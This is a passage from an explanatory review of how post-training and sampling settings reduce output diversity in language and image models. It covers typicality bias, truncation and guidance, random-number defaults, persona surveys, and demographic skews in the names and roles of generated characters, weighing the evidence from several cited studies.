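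For their main test, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more predictable to a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, with standard errors of about 0.07. Each additional standard deviation of difference in predictability raised the more predictable answer's odds of getting the higher rating by 42% to 47%. The estimates of α from all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, were slightly smaller, at 0.46 and 0.49.

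A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* covered four preference datasets and five base models. For 2,500 pairs from each dataset, the researchers counted how often the base model gave a higher probability to the answer that the annotators had preferred. The results ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance would give 50%. The lowest is within sampling error of chance, but most of the others are well above it. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people, agreement was 57.5% to 60.2%.

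These tests show that raters favour predictable answers, but they don't show that predictability is the reason. Clear, well-organised writing is both easier to predict and more helpful than muddled writing. Matching pairs on correctness doesn't control for clarity, and the second test doesn't match the answers on quality at all, so some of the estimated α probably reflects real merit.

The units also differ, because the theory's weight applies to the log-probability of the whole answer, while the HelpSteer test used the average per token. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula with a β of 0.1 gives an exponent of 6.7. If every answer is 200 tokens long, however, the weight on the total is 0.57 divided by 200, or about 0.0029. The exponent is then 1.03 with a β of 0.1, which is almost no sharpening, or 3.9 with a β of 0.001. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect but is weak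 evidence of its size.

Many developers now use AI judges in place of human ones, but typicality bias in human ratings doesn't establish an equal bias in automated ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for a preference for predictable text at each stage of training in two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each judge compared 200 pairs of short stories by models from the other family. When judges were asked which story was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one never rose by as much as one percentage point over the base model's. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out a rise of about five points for the most unequal pairs. Of the two base models, only OLMo-2 leaned towards predictable stories, and only slightly.

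### Who gains from sharpening

When an answer has only two possible values, applying the exponent means squaring both shares, or raising them to a higher power, and then rescaling them to add up to 100%. At power 2, a 60/40 split becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or 69/31 after rescaling.

| Larger group's original share | Power 2 | Power 3 | Power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% |
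| 70% | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

This is pure stereotype exaggeration. Raising the shares to the power γ multiplies their logits by γ, so if the model's original shares matched the workforce, the regression line from the previous section would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of γ.

The effect on names is different because the exponent applies to each name's probability, not to the group's total. In a hypothetical population, the majority makes up 70% and has 100 equally common names, so each name has a probability of 0.7%. One minority makes up 10% but has only 5 names, at 2% each. All other groups together make up 20% and have 100 names, at 0.2% each.

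| Power | Majority (100 names) | Minority with 5 names | Other groups (100 names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 27% | 5% |
| 3 | 46% | 53% | 1% |
| 4 | 23% | 77% | 0.2% |

At power 3, the minority with 5 names grows from a tenth of the characters to more than half. Each of its names was almost three times as common as a majority name, and cubing the probabilities raises that ratio to 23, which outweighs the majority's having twenty times as many names. The other groups started with twice the minority's share and have nearly vanished. In general, at power γ, a group with total share s and n equally common names has a weight of s^γ × n^(1−γ), so when γ is above 1, a group with more names gets a smaller weight for the same share.

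The outcome also depends on what the model has to produce. If the model were asked only for an ethnicity, the same power of 3 would apply directly to the shares of 70%, 10% and 20%. The majority would rise to 97%, and the minority with 5 names would fall to 0.3%. With the same degree of sharpening, two audits of the same model could therefore report opposite biases if one used names in stories and the other used a question about ethnicity.

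This might help explain why surnames such as Chen recur. A fairly small number of surnames covers a large part of the Chinese population, so a character the model makes Chinese has a good chance of being named Chen, whereas the surnames of White American characters are spread over a much longer list. This explanation has not been established, however. Smith is more common than Chen in the United States, so sharpening the national distribution of surnames would produce many Smiths. Sharpening would favor Chen only if Chen were more likely than Smith after a request for a fictional software developer in particular. Testing this would require comparing the probabilities that a base model and its post-trained version assign to full names after that request.

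### Truncation and guidance in image generators

Image generators can also trade variety for typical results, often after training is over. A GAN's generator starts from random numbers, which during training usually come from a bell curve centred on zero. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) found that redrawing any number too far from zero improved the images from a finished model, a method they called the truncation trick. A stricter limit makes each image look better but makes the images more alike, until they all approach the model's most typical output.

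Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, measured how this changes the racial makeup of generated faces. They studied a GAN trained on photographs from Flickr. Annotators labelled a sample of 1,000 of these photographs as 69% White, 4% Black and 27% neither. Without truncation, the GAN showed no racial collapse, since its output matched the training data's balance between Black and White faces to within sampling error. The researchers then applied a version of truncation that pulls every face partway towards the average one. At a setting of 0.5, where 1 means no truncation, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to 0%.

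Truncation increases the share of whichever group is larger in the training data. When the researchers trained a generator on faces that were 80% Black and 20% White, truncation raised the proportion of Black faces in the output. Annotators rated the more truncated faces from the Flickr model as more realistic, so anyone choosing a truncation setting by eye has a reason to pick one that removes faces from minority groups.

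Most newer image generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image appears. Classifier-free guidance makes the result follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it. The software takes the difference between them, multiplies it by a number w, the guidance scale, and adds the result to the prediction without the prompt. At w = 0 the model ignores the prompt, at w = 1 it uses the prompt normally, and at higher values it overshoots. In theory, this targets a distribution of images x for a prompt y proportional to:

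p(x) × p(y|x)^w

Here p(x) is how likely the image is without any prompt, and p(y|x) is how well the prompt fits the image. This time the exponent, w, applies to the fit. A high w makes an image that could only show a nurse more likely relative to one that could show either a nurse or a teacher.

If pictures of women and men fit a prompt equally well, guidance does not change their shares. Otherwise, the group that fits better gains, even if it did not start as the majority. Suppose 60% of the people a model generates are women when it has no prompt, and 50% are women when the prompt names a certain job. Naming the job makes women less likely, so an image of a man fits the prompt better. If all images of the same gender fit equally well, the odds of a woman at guidance scale w are 1.5 × (2/3)^w. Women then make up half of the images at w = 1, which is the unguided model, and 23% at w = 4.

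*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in two real models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. The study compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations, using four wordings for each. The tipping point was 61% women in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share in 96% of the tests for jobs that men dominate in the United States, but in only 40% of those for jobs that women dominate. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75% and 71%.

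The researchers then altered the prediction made without the prompt so that it leaned more towards men. Their explanation implied that the tipping point would move, and it moved to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% in FLUX.2. The difference in amplification between men and women on either side of the tipping point also shrank. This is one of the better-supported mechanisms for a demographic distortion because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

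Settings other than guidance also affect bias. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained diffusion models fixed and varied the procedure that removes the noise. Some settings amplified the biases in the training data and others reduced them. Reward training can also narrow what image models produce. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* describes models that converge on a single style or on overexposed pictures because those earn high rewards.

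### What the theory leaves unexplained

When there are only two options, sharpening can enlarge a majority but can't turn a minority into a majority. If men are 80% of the software developers in the reference model's output, no exponent above 1 will make most of them women. Yet in the persona audit by van der Linden and colleagues, most of the software developers Gemini 2.5 generated were women, and the audit found many similar reversals. Either the models' starting shares were already far from the workforce's, or the training rewarded something other than familiarity. For example, model developers may have rewarded less stereotyped answers, which the theory allows but doesn't predict. The formula would then amplify a small preference for women as it would any other preference.

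Typicality bias also has difficulty explaining how concentrated the outputs are. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which every option should have been equally likely, but models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the leading option's score exceeded its rival's by more than 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. Raising the probabilities to the power of 4 would produce those odds only if the original odds were already about 33 to one. An even distribution stays even at any power, so typicality bias could produce this concentration only with a strong existing preference or a very large exponent.

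Other defaults are uncommon outside generated text. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* that names such as Elias and Elara, which recur constantly in generated stories, are rare in published novels, web text and even the post-training data of a model that uses them. A preference for familiar text should make such names less likely. They could still be likely in one narrow context, such as the opening of a short story by an AI model, but overall frequencies can't show whether they are.

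Under the reward formula, a rare name can become the most likely one. A name with a probability of 1 in 100,000 becomes as likely as one at 1 in 100 if its reward is higher by β × ln(1,000), or about 6.9β. With a β of 0.001, that difference is about 0.007, far too small for a person comparing two stories to notice. But the formula doesn't explain why the rarer name would get a higher reward. Chance could decide between names with equal rewards, since small accidents early in training can grow, but it would not lead models from several companies to the same few names.

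## Experiments that compare models before and after post-training

The reward formula describes how post-training should change a model's probabilities, but to find out how a particular model changed, researchers compare the base model with the assistant built from it. In most of these experiments, they ask the models for random numbers, coin flips or survey answers, because the correct distribution is known and errors are easy to measure.

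### Asking for a 70/30 split

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. In 200 separate requests, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction affected only which single answer it gave. They also told it to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It always answered 1, following the exclusion but not the even split.

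The model favoured one answer even when the instruction did not. It gave 42 in 78% of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52% of requests when told not to pick 42.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the researchers repeated both tests on five other models. A faithful model would give its most common answer to the 70/30 request about 70% of the time. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, it would not give any number much more than 1% of the time.

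| Model | Most common number from 1 to 100 | Most common answer to the 70/30 request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 (78%) | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 (11%) | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 (100%) | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (89%) | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 (91%) | 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 (33%) | 99% |

GPT-5.4 came much closer than GPT-4o, although it missed the 70/30 target by 13 percentage points in a separate run. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also newer than GPT-4o, was worse at choosing numbers. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, still has strong defaults on at least some questions. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city in the world.

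### Why a higher temperature does not help

When asked for a 70/30 split between A and B, GPT-4o scored A 14.75 higher than B, which means odds of about 2.5 million to one. Without that instruction, the difference was 6.5, so the request made the model's choice more lopsided.

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, which halves the difference and cuts the odds to about 1,600 to one, so a user would still almost always see A. A 70/30 split between A and B would need a temperature of about 17, at which nearly every answer would be nonsense.

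Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a similar obstacle in ordinary text from 14 models. They took a partly written answer, tried many possible next tokens, let the model finish each version, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Many sensible but unlikely tokens ranked below nonsensical ones. Raising the temperature therefore moved much of the probability to nonsense, and discarding tokens below a certain rank also removed sensible ones. These losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each step, only 11% remain after ten steps.

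### Describing a distribution without producing it

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe distributions that it failed to reproduce one answer at a time. They tested ten prompts on five target distributions. Eight of the prompts asked for a single answer, and some of these warned the model about its bias, showed it examples or told it to reason step by step. Their average total variation distance from the target ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. The other two prompts asked for a list of 20 answers or for the probabilities, and both averaged 0.03. On the five other models, the distance for lists never exceeded 0.05.

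One of the failed prompts gave the model a correct sampling procedure. The model had to invent a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. It applied this rule correctly, but the numbers it invented all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A.

The successful lists weren't random either. Repeated lists had their items in nearly the same order, which would be extremely unlikely if each item were drawn independently. When the researchers asked for a list of one item, the original failure returned. The model can balance later answers against earlier ones within a list, but not across separate requests.

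*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found the same gap in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For five of six common types of distribution, the model correctly identified the type and its parameters at least 90% of the time, but its samples were far from the target distribution. The best method that left the model's weights unchanged removed only 19% of the error.

The gap also affects opinion research, where some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different personas, defined by race, sex, age, education, income and political party. The combined answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real results. When they instead asked for the overall distribution of answers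 in a single request, without personas, the distance fell to 0.22.

The personas did badly partly because each one's answers hardly varied. When the researchers ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, 57 gave the same answer every time. Real people who share six demographic attributes still disagree. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question didn't help, and the distance was 0.48. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described least accurately, its descriptions were closer to the survey than the personas were, with distances of 0.34 and 0.49. Descriptions were also more accurate than personas on three smaller open models. However, a distance of 0.22 still means more than a fifth of the answers would have to change to match the survey.

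If the same gap applies to invented people, a model could correctly state that about a fifth of American software developers are women and still make every developer it invents a man, or make most of them women. Skewed characters therefore don't prove that a model lacks the right statistics. This is an inference, because Jang and colleagues did not test knowledge of occupations.

### Comparing base models with their assistants

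To test whether post-training causes the failure, Jang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model sample from five target distributions. After instruction tuning, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral v0.3 and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. The base models were also unreliable, and all three missed both of the more complicated targets by a wide margin. On one target, a 70/30 split, the instruction-tuned Llama was more accurate than its base model, missing by 0.02 compared with 0.15.

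Mistral's public description of its assistant mentions supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reward training therefore can't be the only cause.

A base model and an assistant need different prompts, which could account for some of the difference. The base models' prompts included three worked examples before each question, while the assistants' prompts contained only the question. To address this, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to get the total update, then added part, all, or 125% of that update to the base model's weights. The table shows the average distance from the target.

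| Share of the update applied | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, full instruction tuning | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Error rose almost steadily with the size of the change in weights, so that change must be responsible for much of the failure. Another comparison tested whether any further training would have raised error. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and was trained on trillions more tokens, but not on instructions. Its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203 and far below the instruction-tuned version's 0.540. These results are strong evidence that instruction-focused post-training worsens sampling in small open models. They don't establish how large the effect is in the biggest commercial models, whose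 base versions outsiders usually can't test.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, extended the comparison to 15 pairs of open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. Ansari calculated the probability of each answer to a request for a random number from 1 to 30, rather than collecting samples. All 15 assistants were further from an even distribution than their base models. On a scale with a maximum of 0.967, the distance increased least in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966. Discarding the least likely tokens before each draw, as is usual, typically added only 0.035, so the concentration was already in the models' probabilities.

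These probabilities also show that post-training did more than sharpen existing preferences. Gemma's assistant gave 17 a probability of 99.96%, but its base model had given 17 slightly less than an equal share. Raising probabilities to a power keeps them in the same order, so typicality bias alone could not have moved 17 to the top. The most likely number changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. Assistants were also less likely to choose multiples of 10. They typically gave 10 and 20 6% of an equal share, while base models gave them slightly more than an equal share. The two kinds of model again needed different prompt formats, which may have caused some of the reordering.

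Post-training might likewise give a model a default gender or name that its base model did not favour. That would help explain why some models put women in most male-dominated jobs. To confirm this, researchers would have to ask a base model and the assistant trained from it to invent workers for the same jobs.

Other comparisons have found less variety after post-training in longer answers and in simulated opinions. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) collected ten answers to each of 200 questions from both the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B, then grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's answers formed an average of 9.3 groups per question, and the assistant's formed 3.6. All ten of the assistant's answers fell into one group for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

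Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether people simulated by a language model differ from one another or merely give noisy answers. In one task, each simulated person twice chose a colour for words such as "chalk" and "obligation". If people have different associations, two answers from one person should be more alike than answers from two people. Across five pairs of older models with 7 billion parameters, the models trained on human or AI preferences generally showed less of this difference between individuals. No model matched real people, even with personas or a higher temperature. In four of the pairs, both models had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of preference training.

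### Which stage removes the variety

Jang and colleagues tested the base version of OLMo-2 and the versions released after each stage of post-training. The average distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference optimization and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Sampling got worse at each stage, but each stage started from the model produced by the previous one, so these figures can't show what preference optimization or reinforcement learning would have done on its own.

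Karouzos and colleagues found a different pattern in the next generation, Olmo 3, which has several versions. The Think version was trained on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct version on a broader mixture of sources. The table gives each training stage's effect on diversity of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

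| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of Think's loss of diversity came from imitating examples, which left little for preference optimization to remove. This fits the theory that training on narrow data makes a model narrow. Preference optimization removed much more diversity from Instruct, and the two versions ended up almost equally narrow. The paper links the difference to the training data, but Instruct also started from Think's fine-tuned weights and regained some diversity from there, so the two versions are not independent tests of narrow and broad data.

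The researchers trained RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but its answers were considerably worse. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Some of the variety that other versions lost consisted of mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than a tenth of Think's loss of variety remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

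Varied wording can hide a loss of diversity in meaning. Think's stories used a much wider range of word sequences than the base model's, yet were far more alike in meaning. On a set of prompts that included contested political and moral questions, Think lost 78% of its diversity of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures can't identify which viewpoints disappeared, and call for tests across demographic and cultural groups.

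### Outputs that vary too much

Post-training doesn't always leave a model less varied than people. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with human answers to three large social surveys and with programs written by people. For three of the four models, two survey answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two human answers. On the programming tasks, the similarity between a model's solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the similarity between human solutions, where a figure below 1 means that the model's programs were more varied than people's. Further fine-tuning on human examples moved the models towards the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it.

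A model's answers can also be too varied to be accurate when it should nearly always give one answer. When Arabi and colleagues described a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The output was too varied, and it favored heads when almost every flip should have been tails. The same kind of error would produce far too many women in an occupation that is almost entirely male.

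### Choosing between people

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, RandomBench, to test how models make random choices. It has 100 text tasks and 100 image tasks, and in each the model must choose at random between options that are meant to be equivalent. They ran every task 50 times on seven commercial models at a temperature of 1, with reasoning turned off. The models included GPT-5.1 and several released in 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

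The main score divides the entropy of a model's choices by the maximum possible, so an even distribution scores 1 and a single repeated choice scores 0. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, at 0.11 for text and 0.07 for images. Kimi K2.5 scored highest for text, at 0.78, and Grok 4 Fast scored highest for images, at 0.68. All seven models varied less on images than on text.

The most severe collapses in the "Affective and Social Identity" category had little to do with identity. Every model overwhelmingly chose the item labelled "Recommended", and nearly all preferred "90% success rate" to "10% failure rate", which mean the same thing. Only two tasks asked models to choose among people of different professions, ages and genders. The results varied by model, though firefighters, elderly people and young girls were chosen more often than chance would predict. The position of the options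 may explain some of this, since most of the models favoured option C even when all four options were blank. Two tasks are too few to show a general demographic preference.

Language also changed the defaults. In simulated coin flips, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave tails in English but gave heads 90% of the time in French. Kimi K2.5 split 36% to 64% in English but gave one side 98% of the time in Chinese. An audit of generated people in one language may therefore miss different defaults in another. RandomBench includes no base models, so it can't show whether post-training produced any of these preferences.

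Of these experiments, a smaller test by Jang and colleagues comes closest to asking models to invent people. They asked four small assistants for an occupation and for an American city of residence, 200 times each. Qwen3-8B's answers about the city had the same entropy as an even choice between about 1.5 cities, and Qwen2.5-7B's occupations had the same entropy as an even choice between about two. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were much more varied, equivalent to an even choice among about 46 occupations and 28 cities. The researchers didn't ask the base models these questions. The evidence that post-training causes narrowing therefore comes mostly from numbers, letters, opinions and general text, and none of these experiments measured how post-training changes the gender or ethnicity of invented people.

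## The names, jobs and places that language models choose in stories and biographies

A language model asked for a story or fictional biography chooses the character's name, and often the job and place too. These requests therefore test which people a model invents more directly than asking it to simulate coin flips. The audits use finished models, so they can't show which stage of training produced a model's usual choices. Some measure the characters' gender or ethnicity, while others only count names.

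### A student called Juan

Between August and November 2023, Shieh and colleagues ran one of the largest audits of stories written by language models. They tested ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. These models are now obsolete, so the results don't describe current systems. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios about school, work and relationships in the United States, each in two versions. For example, one version of a science-class scenario asked for a story of at most 100 words about an American student who excels. The other asked for an American star student who mentors a struggling one, which requires a dominant character and a subordinate one. Neither version mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. Each model generated 1,000 stories for each of the 100 prompts, or 500,000 stories in total.

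In the neutral versions, the main finding was that the models often left out minority groups. Judging by first names, White characters made up between 71% and 84% of the total, depending on the model and the type of story, and no other group exceeded 13.2%. In stories about work, White characters were typically 1.34 times as common as White people in the US Census, while Middle Eastern and North African characters were 0.22 times as common. Fewer than 3% of the stories about romantic partners showed a couple that wasn't a man and a woman.

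Adding a subordinate character brought many more minority characters into the stories, mostly as the subordinate. The table shows how many times some common names appeared in the school stories, in total across all five models.

| First name | Neutral story | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
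| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

The mentoring prompts produced 75,000 school stories, and about 18% of them included a struggling student named Maria. Claude 2.0 had the most lopsided results for Juan. Shieh and colleagues report that it made him a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. The exact ratio means little because it depends on a single story, and five such stories would have reduced it to 276 to one. But the model clearly made Juan a struggling student far more often than a star.

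This comparison is stronger than most demographic counts because it looks at the same name in both roles. An error in estimating how many Juans are Latino would affect both roles equally, so it couldn't create the gap between them. A simple count of names would miss this gap. In the mentoring stories, Maria appeared 13,944 times in the two roles combined, not far behind Sarah's 16,864, so an auditor who ignored the roles might have praised the models for including so many Latina students.

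The main exception is Amari, a name that mostly belongs to Black Americans. PaLM 2 repeatedly gave the name to star students, so in this case the repetition favoured a Black character.

The wording of the prompts may have widened the gap. In the paper's printed examples, "American" describes only the dominant character, who also comes first. This could lead a model to make the other student a foreigner, as many of the struggling students were. In one story, Maria has just moved from Mexico, and John tutors her in Spanish, her native language. In another, Charlie helps Ahmed, a student from Cairo, with engineering and English. Reversing the order of the characters, or calling both of them American, would test this explanation. Whether or not it is correct, a user who typed the original request would have received these stories.

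Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 for 2,610 stories about couples with two given jobs, such as a nanny and a miner. In 95% of the stories, the couple was a man and a woman. The model tended to give stereotypically female jobs to women and stereotypically male jobs to men, and all the names it chose were common Western ones. However, *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a paper on gender in generated animal stories, cites an earlier finding that ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women in some male-dominated fields as well as in female-dominated ones.

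Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, tested three somewhat newer models on 25 groups of occupations. They found persistent over- and underrepresentation, but used a very different method from Shieh and colleagues. Their prompt required an ethnicity and a gender for every character and requested 24 stories at once, which lets a model balance one character against another. No prompt paired a powerful character with a dependent one, so the results can't show whether newer models still cast Juan as the struggling student.

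### Elias, Mara and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno gave even less instruction. They used five versions of a bare request for a story, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", and sent each one 1,000 times to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Think version of OLMo 3. A fifth model then extracted the first names, professions and settings from the 20,000 stories.

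At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of these stories. The words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one setting (lighthouse). "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%, and two-thirds of the stories had at least one of those three. A longer list, with 50 more words, covered 98% of the stories, and 49.1% of the stories combined a name, a profession and a place from it. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

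People write about lighthouses far less often than language models do. In 272,600 stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts, "lighthouse" appeared in 0.09% and "Elias" in 0.02%. The Reddit writers answered many different prompts, which explains some of the difference but is unlikely to explain a factor of more than 500.

The paper's counts differ greatly between the models, especially for names, although its abstract describes little difference. The table gives occurrences per million words.

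| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,958 |

The name Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's, and Elara in OLMo's. Claude wrote about lighthouses and their keepers more than any other model, but it almost never used any of the three names. The models share this setting and job but differ in the names they use most often. Mozo Quesada and colleagues likewise found that the most common names depend on the model and the language.

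These rates count every mention of a word, so a name repeated ten times in one story counts ten times. They show which models use a name most, but not the share of each model's stories that contain it. Hamilton and Mimno also kept only words that at least half of the models produced. A name that Claude used often but the other models never used would be missing from the list, so each model may be more repetitive than the 11 words suggest.

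A default name usually implies a default gender. Most readers would probably take Elias for a man and Mara and Elara for women, which would make Gemini's typical protagonist male and GPT-5.4-Mini's female. This is only an inference from the names, since the study counted words and did not measure gender or ethnicity.

#### Tracing the words through OLMo 3's training data

OLMo 3's developers publish its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of these words. They found very few of them in the web pages and other documents used to train the base model, even in those that a classifier identified as fiction. The post-training data contained 78,958 stories, and about 3,000 of them (3.8%) had at least one of the 11 words. Most of these were in the supervised fine-tuning data, but they made up a larger share of the stories in later stages, rising from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning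 to 8.0% in preference optimization and 10.9% in reinforcement learning.

The pattern is clearer for "Elara", the name OLMo uses most often, than the overall figure of 3.8% suggests. "Elara" appeared 108 times per million words in the post-training fiction, but practically never in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. OLMo's own stories used the name about 60 times as often as the post-training fiction did.

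This shows that the words were in the data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call the tracing "an end-to-end attribution", which is too strong, because Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain OLMo without the 3,000 stories to see whether Elara and the lighthouses would disappear. They also counted words only in the preferred answer of each preference pair. Preference optimization responds to the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, so if the rejected stories had just as many lighthouses, those pairs would not have made the model more likely to write about lighthouses.

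Some of the stories may also have come from other language models, since OLMo 3 Think was trained partly on text that other models wrote. OLMo would then have inherited those models' defaults, but this would not explain where the other models got them. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that companies train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and that harmless tales of keepers and clockmakers remain. They leave this idea for future research.

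Retraining would be the most direct test, but it would be cheaper to generate stories with each of OLMo 3's public intermediate versions and see at which stage Elara becomes the dominant name. Researchers can't trace the name this way in Claude, Gemini or GPT, because their developers keep the training data private.

### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Different characters recur when language models write biographies of experts. Brzozowski and Chung wrote 30 prompts for a single fictional expert, such as a marine biologist or the lead author of a paper, and 30 for a pair, such as co-authors or the heroes of a thriller. They ran both sets on nine versions of Claude and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also ran the single-expert prompts on ten versions of GPT, and the pair prompts on some of those versions. The table gives the results for Claude in order of release.

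| Claude version | Elena Vasquez (single prompts) | Elena Vasquez (pair prompts) | Marcus Chen (pair prompts) | Both together (pair prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 23% | 20% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 27% | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 13% | 3% | 3% |
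| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 7% | 3% | 3% |

Each percentage comes from 30 answers, one per prompt. The 23% for Sonnet 4 represents 7 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 41%. The zero for Sonnet 4.6 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, so 30 answers are too few to support the paper's description of the couple as "fully extinct" in that version.

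Brzozowski and Chung conclude that the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appear together far more often than chance would predict. The counts for Sonnet 4 don't support this. Elena Vasquez appeared in 18 of the 30 pair answers and Marcus Chen in 9, so independent choices would have put them together in about 5 answers, and they appeared together in 7. The evidence is stronger for all nine versions combined, which had 26 joint appearances when independent choices would have produced about 13. Part of that excess could come from the prompts, because a request that suits one stock scientist may also suit the other.

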